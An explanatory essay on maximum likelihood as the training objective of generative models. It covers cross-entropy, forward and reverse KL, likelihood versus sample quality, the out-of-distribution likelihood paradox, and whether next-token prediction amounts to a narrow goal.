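# Maximum likelihood as the training objective of generative models, and whether it describes what they optimise

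## Likelihood and how it is used to train a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as text, images or sound, and produces new ones. The language models behind chatbots are generative models, and so are the systems that draw a picture from a written description. Most generative models learn, exactly or approximately, by a statistical method called maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the examples in the collection as probable as possible according to the model. The method is about a century old, but it is now used to train models with billions of parameters on text from much of the public internet.

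The common claim that a language model has a single narrow goal, to predict the next word, combines a fact about training with a guess about what the finished model does. The fact can be stated exactly with only a little mathematics.

### Giving a probability to a sentence

A deep generative model, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data with very many dimensions. A probability distribution shares out a total of one among all the things that could occur. If only the letters A, B and C can occur, three numbers are enough. For text, the things that could occur are all possible strings, so "The cat sat on the mat" gets some tiny share and the same words in reverse order get a far tinier one. For an image, they are all possible settings of all the pixels. (Where pixel values vary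 continuously, the shares become densities and the sums become integrals, but the argument stays the same.)

A high probability means only that the model would generate the string often, not that the string is true or of good quality. A popular misconception can easily have a higher probability than its correction.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no table could list their probabilities. A network can instead compute a raw score for any given string, and an exponential makes that score positive. But turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing each one by the total over every possible string. Lai and colleagues identify this total as the central computational obstacle in the field.

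Autoregressive models, the kind that generate a sequence one element at a time, get round the obstacle with the chain rule of probability. Write q for the model's distribution and x₁, x₂, …, xₜ for the tokens of a sequence. Then

q(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, gives "cat" 0.002 after "The", and gives "sat" 0.04 after "The cat". The probability of the opening "The cat sat" is then 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.04, or four in a million. Each factor is a distribution over one vocabulary, so the total to divide by has 50,000 terms and a computer adds them up without trouble.

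The chain rule is an identity, so any distribution over whole texts determines a distribution over next tokens for every possible beginning. Conversely, a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution over whole texts right, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. "It predicts the next token" and "it represents a distribution over documents" therefore describe the same mathematical object. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this to the "autocomplete" picture of language models. Leaving computation aside, they think it is statistically no more significant than the fact that a human speaker produces one word at a time.

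### The objective

A training set has n examples, x₁ to xₙ, each a whole text or image. If we treat them as independent draws, the probability of the entire set under the model is the product q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(xₙ). This product, as a function of the model's parameters, is the likelihood.

A product of millions of tiny numbers is hopeless to compute with. The usual remedy, which *Generative Models* (2026) gives in its derivation, is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the parameters that maximise one also maximise the other. Maximum likelihood training therefore raises the average log-likelihood:

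(1/n) × (log q(x₁) + log q(x₂) + … + log q(xₙ))

For text, the chain rule also makes each q(x) a product, so the log-likelihood of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Engineers usually minimise the negative log-likelihood. Its average, per example or per token, is called cross-entropy, and it is the "loss" that people plot when they train a language model.

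The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculates, using natural logarithms, that a token adds about 0.693 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.605 if the model gave it 0.01. A probability of one adds nothing, and a probability of zero would add infinity. He also explains that the software creates the targets by shifting the text along by one position, so five tokens supply four predictions with their answers, and nobody has to label anything. A mask inside the network blocks each position from later tokens. During this training the model bases each prediction on the real preceding text, whereas during generation it uses the user's prompt and its own earlier choices.

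Maximising likelihood is also a way of bringing two distributions together. Let f(x) be the share of the training set that consists of the item x. *Data augmentation using diffusion models to enhance inverse Ising inference* (2025), a physics paper, builds f by counting relative frequencies in just this way. Averaging over the training set is then the same as weighting each possible item by f, and the cross-entropy becomes

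H(f, q) = −Σ f(x) log q(x)

with the sum running over all possible items. Adding and subtracting Σ f(x) log f(x) splits it in two:

H(f, q) = −Σ f(x) log f(x) + Σ f(x) log (f(x) / q(x))

The left-hand term is the entropy of the training data, which measures how varied they are. It does not contain q, so changing the parameters does not affect it. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from data to model, or forward KL, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Raising the likelihood, lowering the cross-entropy and lowering the forward KL are therefore equivalent. The divergence is called "forward" because the average is taken over the data. Minimising the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs, leads to different compromises in how the model fits the data.

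### Ten letters

A small example shows which models this objective favours. Suppose the training set is ten letters, six of them A, three B and one C, and the model can assign any probabilities to the three letters. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is measured in bits and can be read as the average number of binary digits per letter that a code designed for the model would need. The table compares four candidate models on cross-entropy and two other scores that might seem equally sensible.

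| Probabilities for A, B, C | Cross-entropy in bits (lower is better) | Average probability given to the observed letter (higher is better) | Success rate of the top guess (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The maximum likelihood model is the one in the top row, whose probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Its loss of 1.30 bits is the entropy of the data, so no model can go lower. A model that puts most of its probability on A does worse than one that spreads its probability evenly, and a model that puts all of it on A has infinite loss as soon as a B appears. Despite its name, maximum likelihood therefore rewards matching the observed frequencies rather than settling on the most likely answer.

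The logarithm makes computation easier here, but it also affects which model scores highest. If training maximised the average probability of the observed letters, without the logarithm, the highest-scoring model would be the one that always produces A.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by quoting a distribution other than the one they believe in. The rule is strictly proper if quoting any other distribution gives a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, log q(x), is strictly proper because, when outcomes follow a distribution p, quoting q instead of p lowers the expected score by exactly the KL divergence from p to q, which is positive unless the two are equal.

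Of the other two columns in the table, the success rate of the top guess is proper but not strictly proper, since three quite different models tie at 0.60. The average probability is not proper, and Gneiting and Raftery note that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of whatever they think most likely.

The logarithmic score and the Brier score, which uses squared differences between forecast and outcome, are both strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus grades its human forecasters by the logarithmic score. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Every score that is both proper and local is a rescaled logarithm, up to a term that does not depend on the forecast. Locality matters for text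 because a score that required the probabilities of all 10⁹⁴ alternatives would be useless.

Even so, other scoring rules can replace the logarithm. Shao and colleagues applied the Brier score and another strictly proper rule to each next-token prediction separately, where the only alternatives are the tokens in the vocabulary. They reported substantial gains in translation and summarisation from changing only the loss, though they used the new losses on their largest models only in a late round of tuning.

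### One step of training

For three letters anyone can write down the best model. For a network with billions of parameters nobody can, so training approaches it in small steps. The procedure takes a small batch of examples and computes their average log-likelihood. It then works out, by the method called backpropagation, how much that average would change if each parameter moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, and the basic update is

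new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient of the batch's average log-likelihood

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The optimisers in actual use rescale this step in various ways, but the direction still comes from the gradient.

A language model produces one raw score per token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. When a particular token appears in the data, the gradient for its score is one minus its current probability, and the gradient for every other token's score is minus that token's current probability. Following the gradient therefore raises the observed token's score and lowers all the others, with the largest reductions for the tokens that had the most probability.

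The ten-letter model starts with a probability of one third each for A, B and C. Before scaling by the learning rate, a single A raises the score of A by two thirds and lowers the scores of B and C by one third each. Averaged over all ten letters, the change in each score is the letter's observed frequency minus the model's probability: +0.27 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.23 for C. The changes reach zero when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training then stops raising the probability of A, even though A is the most common letter.

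In a real network, the scores cannot change independently because the same parameters serve every context. As Raschka describes, the update reaches all of these parameters, from the table that represents tokens as lists of numbers to the final output layer. A step that makes one observed continuation more probable therefore also shifts the predictions for a great many other contexts, including many that never appear in the training set. The step does not depend on whether the text is true. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that general pre-training does not explicitly link a chain of reasoning to the correct answer, beyond any link already in the training text.

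### The data in hand and the data in general

So far "the data" has meant the training set. Its distribution f, called the empirical distribution, puts equal weight on each training example and none elsewhere. Ideally, the model would instead match the data distribution p, from which the examples supposedly came, but nobody can evaluate p. Lai and colleagues state the objective as an average over p and then replace it with an average over the finite sample, on the common assumption that the sample consists of independent draws. That assumption is plainly an idealisation for web text.

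Fitting a model to the sample frequencies f instead of the source's true probabilities can make it worse at predicting new data. Suppose the source of the ten letters produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The fitted model scored 1.30 bits on the ten letters, but it will average about 1.55 on new letters from the same source, where the true distribution would average about 1.49. If the source could also produce a D but none appeared in the sample, the fitted model would give D zero probability, and its loss would be infinite when a D did appear. Strict properness does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the best average score goes to the distribution the average is taken over, which in training is f.

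Gneiting and Raftery cite the standard result that, with a strictly proper score, the best-fitting parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows, provided the family of models contains the true distribution. Ten thousand letters would be enough for the toy case. Long texts are harder because almost every document in a training set is unique, and f gives no probability to any document outside the set. Kalai and colleagues remark that learning a model equal to the training distribution p would require a prohibitive amount of data.

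### After the first stage

A modern language model is trained in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns by maximum likelihood to predict the tokens of a huge and varied body of text, and the result is called a base model. Everything after this is commonly called post-training. In fine-tuning, training continues on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses, and usually keeps the same next-token loss (some recipes, Raschka notes, count only the tokens of the response). In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward signal based on human preferences or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. "Trained by maximum likelihood" therefore fully describes how a base model is trained, but covers only part of the training of most chatbots.

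### Three things "optimise" can mean

People who say that a generator optimises likelihood may mean that its training procedure does. This is literally correct for pre-training, where an algorithm changes the parameters to increase the average log-likelihood of the training data.

They may instead be talking about generation. By then the parameters are fixed, and a separate procedure, called sampling or decoding, produces an output from the model's distribution. This procedure may search for a highly probable output, but it does not have to. The same fitted ten-letter model will produce a C one time in ten if the procedure draws at random, and an A every time if it takes the most probable letter.

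Or they may mean that the trained model itself pursues likelihood, as a chess program pursues checkmate, by internally comparing possible outputs and choosing among them according to how far they would serve that end. This is a claim about the mechanism that training has produced, and the training objective alone cannot establish it. For example, a technician can minimise a thermometer's error by adjusting it until its readings agree with a reference instrument. The thermometer then gives accurate readings without minimising anything itself. A large neural network is far more complicated than a thermometer and might contain a search of its own, but finding out requires examining the network and its behaviour.

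## What the likelihood score rewards and what it barely notices

No real model of text or images brings the forward KL to zero. The errors that remain after training depend on how much each kind adds to the loss.

A model can err by giving too little probability to things that occur or by giving probability to things that never occur. The first error can increase the loss without limit. If an item makes up 1% of the data, each halving of the model's probability for it adds 0.01 bits to the average loss.

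The second error has no term of its own in the sum, because an item that never occurs has a weight of zero. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) accordingly describes the objective, on any finite dataset, as indifferent to everything outside that dataset. Producing nonsense still raises the loss indirectly, because probabilities must total one and any probability given to nonsense is taken from real items. If an otherwise perfect model produces nonsense a fraction w of the time, every real item has only 1 − w times the probability it should have, and the loss per item rises by −log₂(1 − w) bits. That is 0.15 bits if a tenth of the output is nonsense, and one bit if half of it is. Even one bit is very little, because an item here is a whole image or document, whose total loss can be thousands of bits.

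Reverse KL exchanges the two roles. With p for the data distribution and q for the model, it is

Σ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x))

and the average now runs over what the model produces. An output that the real source could never produce makes this sum infinite. A model that reproduces half of the data perfectly and never produces the other half has a reverse KL of just one bit, while its forward KL is infinite.

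### Two clusters and one bell curve

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two measures can differ. Half of the data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred at −3, and the other half follow one centred at +3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model is a single Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation training can set freely.

A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has the same mean and variance as the data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.04. The fitted curve covers both clusters but is highest halfway between them. About 38% of the model's samples fall between −1.5 and 1.5, compared with just over 0.1% of the data.

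The obvious alternative is a narrow Gaussian that matches the right-hand cluster and leaves out the left-hand one. Each measure strongly prefers a different candidate:

| Model | Forward KL in bits | Reverse KL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 51 | 1.0 |

Nearly all of the narrow model's 51 bits come from the left-hand cluster, which lies twelve standard deviations from the model's mean. The wide model's 8.3 bits come mostly from the samples it generates where there are no data.

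Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, made the same kind of comparison by fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood spread the Gaussian over all the data and the empty regions between clusters. Two other measures of mismatch, one of them related to the objective of adversarial image generators, produced a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) argues that when a model lacks the capacity to match the data, forward KL forces its density to spread too far, which may explain the blurry images that likelihood training often gives.

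The two divergences are minimised by different parameters only because the model has a single peak. A mixture of two Gaussians could match the data exactly, and both divergences would then be zero at the same parameters.

### Good pictures with bad scores, and the reverse

Theis and colleagues also showed that in high dimensions, no one can judge a model's likelihood from its samples, or its samples from its likelihood. Their argument uses two constructions and needs no experiment.

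The first is a lookup table that stores the training images. To generate a sample, it returns one of them with noise too faint to see. The samples look perfect, but the table gives almost no probability to any image it has not stored, so its likelihood on new images is very low.

Researchers usually quote image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the loss for an image divided by the number of values in it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each one of 256 brightness levels. If the faint noise has a standard deviation of one level, and a new image differs from its nearest stored neighbour by a typical 20 levels per value, the table's loss is about 290 bits per dimension. A model that treated all 256 levels as equally likely would have a loss of 8.

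The second construction goes the other way, and Theis and colleagues credit it to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model p with an excellent likelihood and mix it with a model that produces pure noise:

q(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × noise(x)

Ninety-nine samples in a hundred are now garbage. But every real image keeps at least a hundredth of the probability that p gave it, so its loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Papers normally report these scores to two decimal places, so the increase usually wouldn't show.

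If the lookup table replaces the noise, the mixture produces near-copies of real photographs 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 6.6 bits. This change can make a model's samples realistic while barely lowering its likelihood, so Theis and colleagues conclude that sample quality and likelihood are largely independent.

The construction shows that a model with a good score in bits per dimension can produce samples of almost any quality. Nobody trains a model that is 99% noise, and training would remove the noise if it could, since doing so still gains a few bits. But that concerns what training tends to find, not what can be inferred from a score after training.

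A model with dreadful samples can still be useful. The mixture completes a real photograph from one half nearly as well as p alone, because the noise component gives that half such a tiny probability that p almost entirely determines the prediction. Theis and colleagues make the same point about removing noise and classification.

Text is different if the error can enter at every token. Suppose a language model picks a random token 1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged. Its loss rises by at most 0.015 bits per token, but about 63% of its hundred-token passages contain at least one random token. Each random token also becomes part of the text the model continues from.

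### Huszár's case against likelihood

*How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) began with that last problem. An autoregressive model never continues its own text during training, so after one unlikely choice in generation it may have to continue text unlike anything in the training data. Researchers had noticed that models often failed to recover and produced apparently random strings.

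One proposed remedy, scheduled sampling, sometimes replaced the real preceding symbols with the model's own choices during training. Huszár showed that the resulting score is not proper in Gneiting and Raftery's sense. When the model's choices replace all the real symbols, the score is best for a model that ignores the preceding symbols and matches only the overall frequencies at each position. The method had contributed to a winning entry in an image-captioning competition, and Huszár could only speculate about why it worked there.

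In his own view, likelihood is the wrong objective when the only purpose is to generate realistic samples. He expressly excluded uses such as compression and removing noise. People judge such a model by looking at its outputs, and he assumed that an output looks more unnatural the more it surprises the observer. He also assumed that a practised observer's expectations match the true distribution p. A good generator should therefore keep the average of −log p(x) low over its own outputs. Likelihood training swaps the roles of the two distributions, keeping the average of −log q(x) low over the data, where q is the model's distribution.

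On its own, Huszár's criterion would favour a model that always produced the single most probable output. He therefore added the entropy of the model's outputs as a reward for variety, and the combination is exactly reverse KL. In *How to Train your Generative Models?*, a blog post about the paper, he called forward KL "liberal" because it admits some implausible samples in order to cover everything, and reverse KL "conservative" because it misses plausible samples in order to avoid implausible ones.

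There is an obvious practical reply, and Huszár made it himself. Reverse KL requires the value of p(x) for whatever the model produces, and nobody knows p. If the training set stands in for it, every new output has probability zero and the divergence is infinite. Forward KL needs only examples from p. (Reinforcement learning can use a reverse KL during post-training because the comparison there is with another model, whose probabilities a computer can evaluate.)

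Huszár proposed an indirect method using adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real examples from generated ones and the generator learns to produce examples that the second network classifies as real. In theory, this approximately minimises a measure between the two divergences, and changing the proportion of real to generated examples moves that measure closer to one or the other.

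The other reply is that the conflict depends on the model being too limited. Huszár stressed that minimising either divergence recovers the true distribution if the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. Current networks are far more flexible than those of 2015, so the conflict should have shrunk, though we can't infer by how much from this kind of argument.

There is also some evidence that trained generators can produce too little variety. *Imaginative Generative AI* (Farnia, Goli and Gohari, 2026) cites earlier work by Farnia and others in which generated images were less varied than the real images used for training. Those measurements depend on how a separate network represents the images, and they cover generators with various training objectives, but they still count against the assumption that a trained generator will err towards too much variety. The theory predicts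 excess spread for the best fit within a limited family of models, which an actual training run may not reach.

Huszár's premise is also open to question. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) argues that realism depends on whether an image could plausibly have come from the distribution, not on whether its probability is high. These two criteria differ greatly in high dimensions.

### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

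A model that has learned the distribution of its training data should give a low likelihood to inputs unlike that data. Researchers had hoped to use this to flag such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, an image model built from reversible steps so that its likelihood can be calculated exactly.

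A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average loss of 3.46 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its loss averaged only 2.39. The log-likelihood of a house-number image was therefore about 3,300 bits higher, on average, than that of a CIFAR-10 image, even though the model's training data contained no house numbers.

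A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, scoring them at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing. Two other kinds of generator behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this, for a simplified version of Glow, by pixel statistics. The pixel values of house-number images vary less than those of CIFAR-10 images and lie within their range, so the house-number images fall where the model's density is high.

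The ten-letter model from the previous section does something very similar, even though it fits its data perfectly. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a long string of its own output scores about 1.30 bits per letter, while a foreign dataset made only of As would score 0.74. A thousand As is the most probable thousand-letter string, but the model would produce it only about once in 2⁷³⁷ attempts. Each ordinary mixed string is much less probable, but there are so many of them that together they take almost all the probability. Statisticians call this collection the typical set.

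A model can assign very high likelihood to a kind of input that it almost never generates. Maximum likelihood training does not prevent this, because it compares different models on the same data and so does not require a model to score familiar data higher than unfamiliar data.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises the rival explanations proposed since. Some researchers attribute the effect to the typical set. Others blame estimation error, meaning that the trained models are not accurate enough. Still others think that low-level features shared by most images affect the likelihood much more than the content does. The string of As proves that the effect can occur without estimation error, but error may still contribute to it in real image models.

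Making a model more accurate does not reliably make it better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with a simple density model that assigned high likelihood to familiar data. As the researchers deliberately made the model cruder, it became steadily better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

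In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attributed likelihood's failure to detect unfamiliar images to modelling pixels directly. They passed each image through a network already trained to summarise visual content, then modelled the distribution of the summaries. The likelihood of these summaries detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods. This is consistent with the finding in the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), since tables of measurements do not consist of thousands of neighbouring pixels.

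The problem persists when the model works on pixels. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restored the expected order by applying stronger disturbances to inputs that were less similar to a bank of familiar examples. The correction still worked when the model received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the information came from the comparison with the bank rather than from the model's likelihood.

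### Likelihood and quality in current image models

Most recent measurements concern diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The usual automatic measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large batch of generated images with real ones, using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better, but it matches human judgement imperfectly, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model can have a low FID even when it fails to generate whole kinds of image.

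In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared two existing diffusion models: VDM, trained for likelihood, and EDM, trained for image quality. They then combined the two without further training. EDM ran the early steps, in which the image emerges from heavy noise, and VDM ran the last steps, in which the remaining noise is almost imperceptible.

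| Model | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet, 32 × 32: bits per dimension | ImageNet, 32 × 32: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM (quality) | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM (likelihood) | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Combination | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

The combined model equals or slightly beats the better of the two models in every column, which shows that likelihood and quality need not conflict, even though the separate models suggest that they do. On CIFAR-10 it improves on EDM by 0.58 bits per dimension, or nearly 1,800 bits per image, while FID hardly changes. The gain comes from fine pixel statistics that a viewer can scarcely see, whereas quality depends mainly on the overall structure, which the early steps determine. Theis and colleagues made a similar claim ten years earlier, but they used a contrived mixture instead of working models. The images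 here are tiny, though, and the best point for the switch has to be found by trial.

*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) also finds that models with better log-likelihoods often have slightly worse FID scores. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studies averaging several diffusion models and finds that neither the training loss nor the closely related likelihood reliably predicts how FID will change.

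Likelihood is no better at picking out the best images from a single model. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 12,000 images with one diffusion model and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The top-ranked images were mostly simple, with clean backgrounds, and did not look noticeably better. Huszár's observer would find a plain wall more natural than a busy street if they judged images by likelihoods like this model's.

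The most detailed comparison with human judgement is *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026), which tested 25 openly available image and video generators. The method adds noise to a picture, measures how badly the model removes it, and averages the error over many noise levels as a stand-in for negative log-likelihood. People separately rated how natural the same pictures looked.

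Across different pictures, a model's loss was almost unrelated to the ratings of unnaturalness, with median correlations from −0.20 to 0.24 depending on the set of pictures. This is probably because the loss mostly reflects how complicated a picture is. When Fukiage deleted an object's shadow from a rendered scene, making the scene physically impossible, the loss went down in every model. In the five models that work directly on pixels, the loss also tended to fall as blurring or heavy compression made pictures look worse to people.

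The result changed when Fukiage compared two versions of the same picture with nearly equal simple pixel statistics. In one test, the altered version showed a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down. In the other, the shadows, reflections or direction of the light no longer matched the objects. A model's loss now tended to rise more when people's ratings fell more, with a median correlation of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting. The models were also much less sensitive to the altered features when the whole face was upside down, as people are known to be.

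Some of the 25 models may have been trained later on human preferences, which could explain part of the agreement. Such training cannot easily explain all of it, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.83 on faces and its training recipe includes no explicit step of that kind. The raters also knew what sort of alteration to look for, so their ratings don't quite measure spontaneous impressions.

The old dissociation between likelihood and visual quality therefore still holds when comparing unrelated pictures, and largely holds when comparing models by their average score. It is much weaker when the content stays fixed and only the relations between its parts change. A model's likelihood contains information about whether a face or a shadow looks right, but this information makes up a small part of the raw score, most of which reflects the number of bits needed to describe the pixels.

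## In what sense the objective is single and narrow

A likelihood score may contain information about faces, shadows or grammar, but training uses only the total. Many people conclude from this that a language model has a single narrow goal.

### The case for narrowness

Average log-likelihood depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the training text. It doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, useful or new, so two models with the same loss count as equally good even when one states falsehoods that the other avoids. The logarithmic score is also local, which means that a model gets credit only for the probability it gave to the exact wording that occurred, and none for the probability it gave to an equally good wording the writer didn't choose.

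Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, writes that behind every application is "a model doing just that one thing", which is producing likely continuations. The paper gives three example prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads to Neil Armstrong, "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to the Shire, and "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star". A reader recognises a fact about the world, a fact about an invented world and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the bare model, without the chatbot software around it, produces all three in the same way.

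Critics of machine creativity make similar arguments. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) point out in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* that these models are "not trained to directly maximize value, novelty, or surprise", the three properties by which Margaret Boden defined creative work. The computer scientist David Poole describes generation as "plagiarism, one word at a time" in *Why AI can't take over creative writing*. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), who want to change the objective, call it "surprisingly narrow" in *Beyond Tokens*.

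The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject the "just next-token prediction" view and quote Shanahan as a clear exponent of it. They think the question matters because it is hard to see how a mere next-token predictor could threaten humanity or deserve blame for biased output. But Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies holding such a reductionist view. He was discussing when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he wishes he had written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

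The critics describe the formula correctly. It is much less clear that a simple formula makes for a simple task.

### One number, many requirements

Average log-likelihood on new text is highest only when the model gives the right next-token distribution after every beginning that can occur. For a half-finished computer program, that distribution depends on the rules of the programming language, and for a half-finished chess game, on which moves players of that strength tend to choose. A single number can measure all these predictions because it is a sum with a term for each position in the text, and a sufficiently flexible model can bring every term to its best value at once.

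Grzankowski and colleagues compare two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that description cannot explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, turned this into an argument about training. Researchers at the time usually trained a separate model for each task, on examples of inputs with correct outputs. But ordinary text can contain a task, an input and an output in sequence, such as an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. Training for a task usually counts the loss on the output tokens only, and this is one part of a language model's loss, which counts every token. A model that minimises the full loss therefore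 also minimises the loss on the task.

This step assumes that the model can get every position right. If its capacity is limited, doing better at one position may mean doing worse at another. Radford and colleagues called their setting "slightly toy" and said the real problem was whether training could reach the optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with task-specific training.

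GPT-2 was trained only on web pages and then tested on other tasks. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, which equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had learned from the test's 127,000 training examples. This was early evidence that models learn particular tasks by predicting general text.

The sum also limits the argument. The requirements are as varied as the data, but each kind of text counts in proportion to how many tokens it has, regardless of its importance. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in a million. If a model improves its prediction of each of those tokens by five bits, its average loss falls by only 0.000005 bits per token, and a tiny improvement in predicting commas could lower the loss more.

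### Prediction as compression

Cross-entropy in bits can be read as a code length, as with the ten letters, and a method called arithmetic coding turns a language model into such a code. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's piece, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the last piece equals the probability of the whole text, and a binary number that identifies this piece needs about −log₂(width) digits. "The cat sat", with its probability of four in a million, takes about 18 bits, compared with 88 for eleven characters at eight bits each. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

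Any regularity that makes text more predictable also shortens the compressed file, whether it is a spelling rule, a multiplication table or the plot of a novel. This is the best reason to think of likelihood as a very general objective. But a bit saved on spelling counts the same as a bit saved on reasoning, so we can't tell from the file's size which regularities the model has learned.

People measured the predictability of English before language models existed. According to the essay *The Objective Wars*, Claude Shannon asked people in 1951 to guess the next character of a passage from about a hundred preceding ones. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The estimate is 4.75 bits if we know only that there are 27 possible characters, and about 4.1 if we also know how common each one is.

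Radford and colleagues report 0.98 bits per character for the largest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 characters, although they had removed Wikipedia from its training data. The passages and the amount of context differ from Shannon's, so this figure doesn't show whether the model predicts better than his volunteers. On unreduced Wikipedia text, the loss fell from 1.16 bits per byte for the smallest of their four models to 0.93 for the largest. Since a byte is eight bits, the largest model could compress this text to less than 12% of its original size, not counting the model itself, which the receiver also needs. The model's 1.5 billion parameters take up about three gigabytes at two bytes each, while the uncompressed text takes up a tenth of a gigabyte.

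### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The author of the page can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right meets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which no known method does quickly when the numbers are large. With primes of a hundred digits, a model that cannot factor pays more than 300 bits for the first one. (The second is then a matter of division.)

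His other examples are less contrived. A model would have to anticipate results that scientists learned by running an experiment. It also has to predict, in a single pass, the finished version of a text that people revised for hours. The usual equivalence between predicting tokens and generating whole documents doesn't remove this difficulty. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the equivalence as statistical, so it leaves out the work of computing the predictions. Predicting a person's mistakes can also take more knowledge than the person has.

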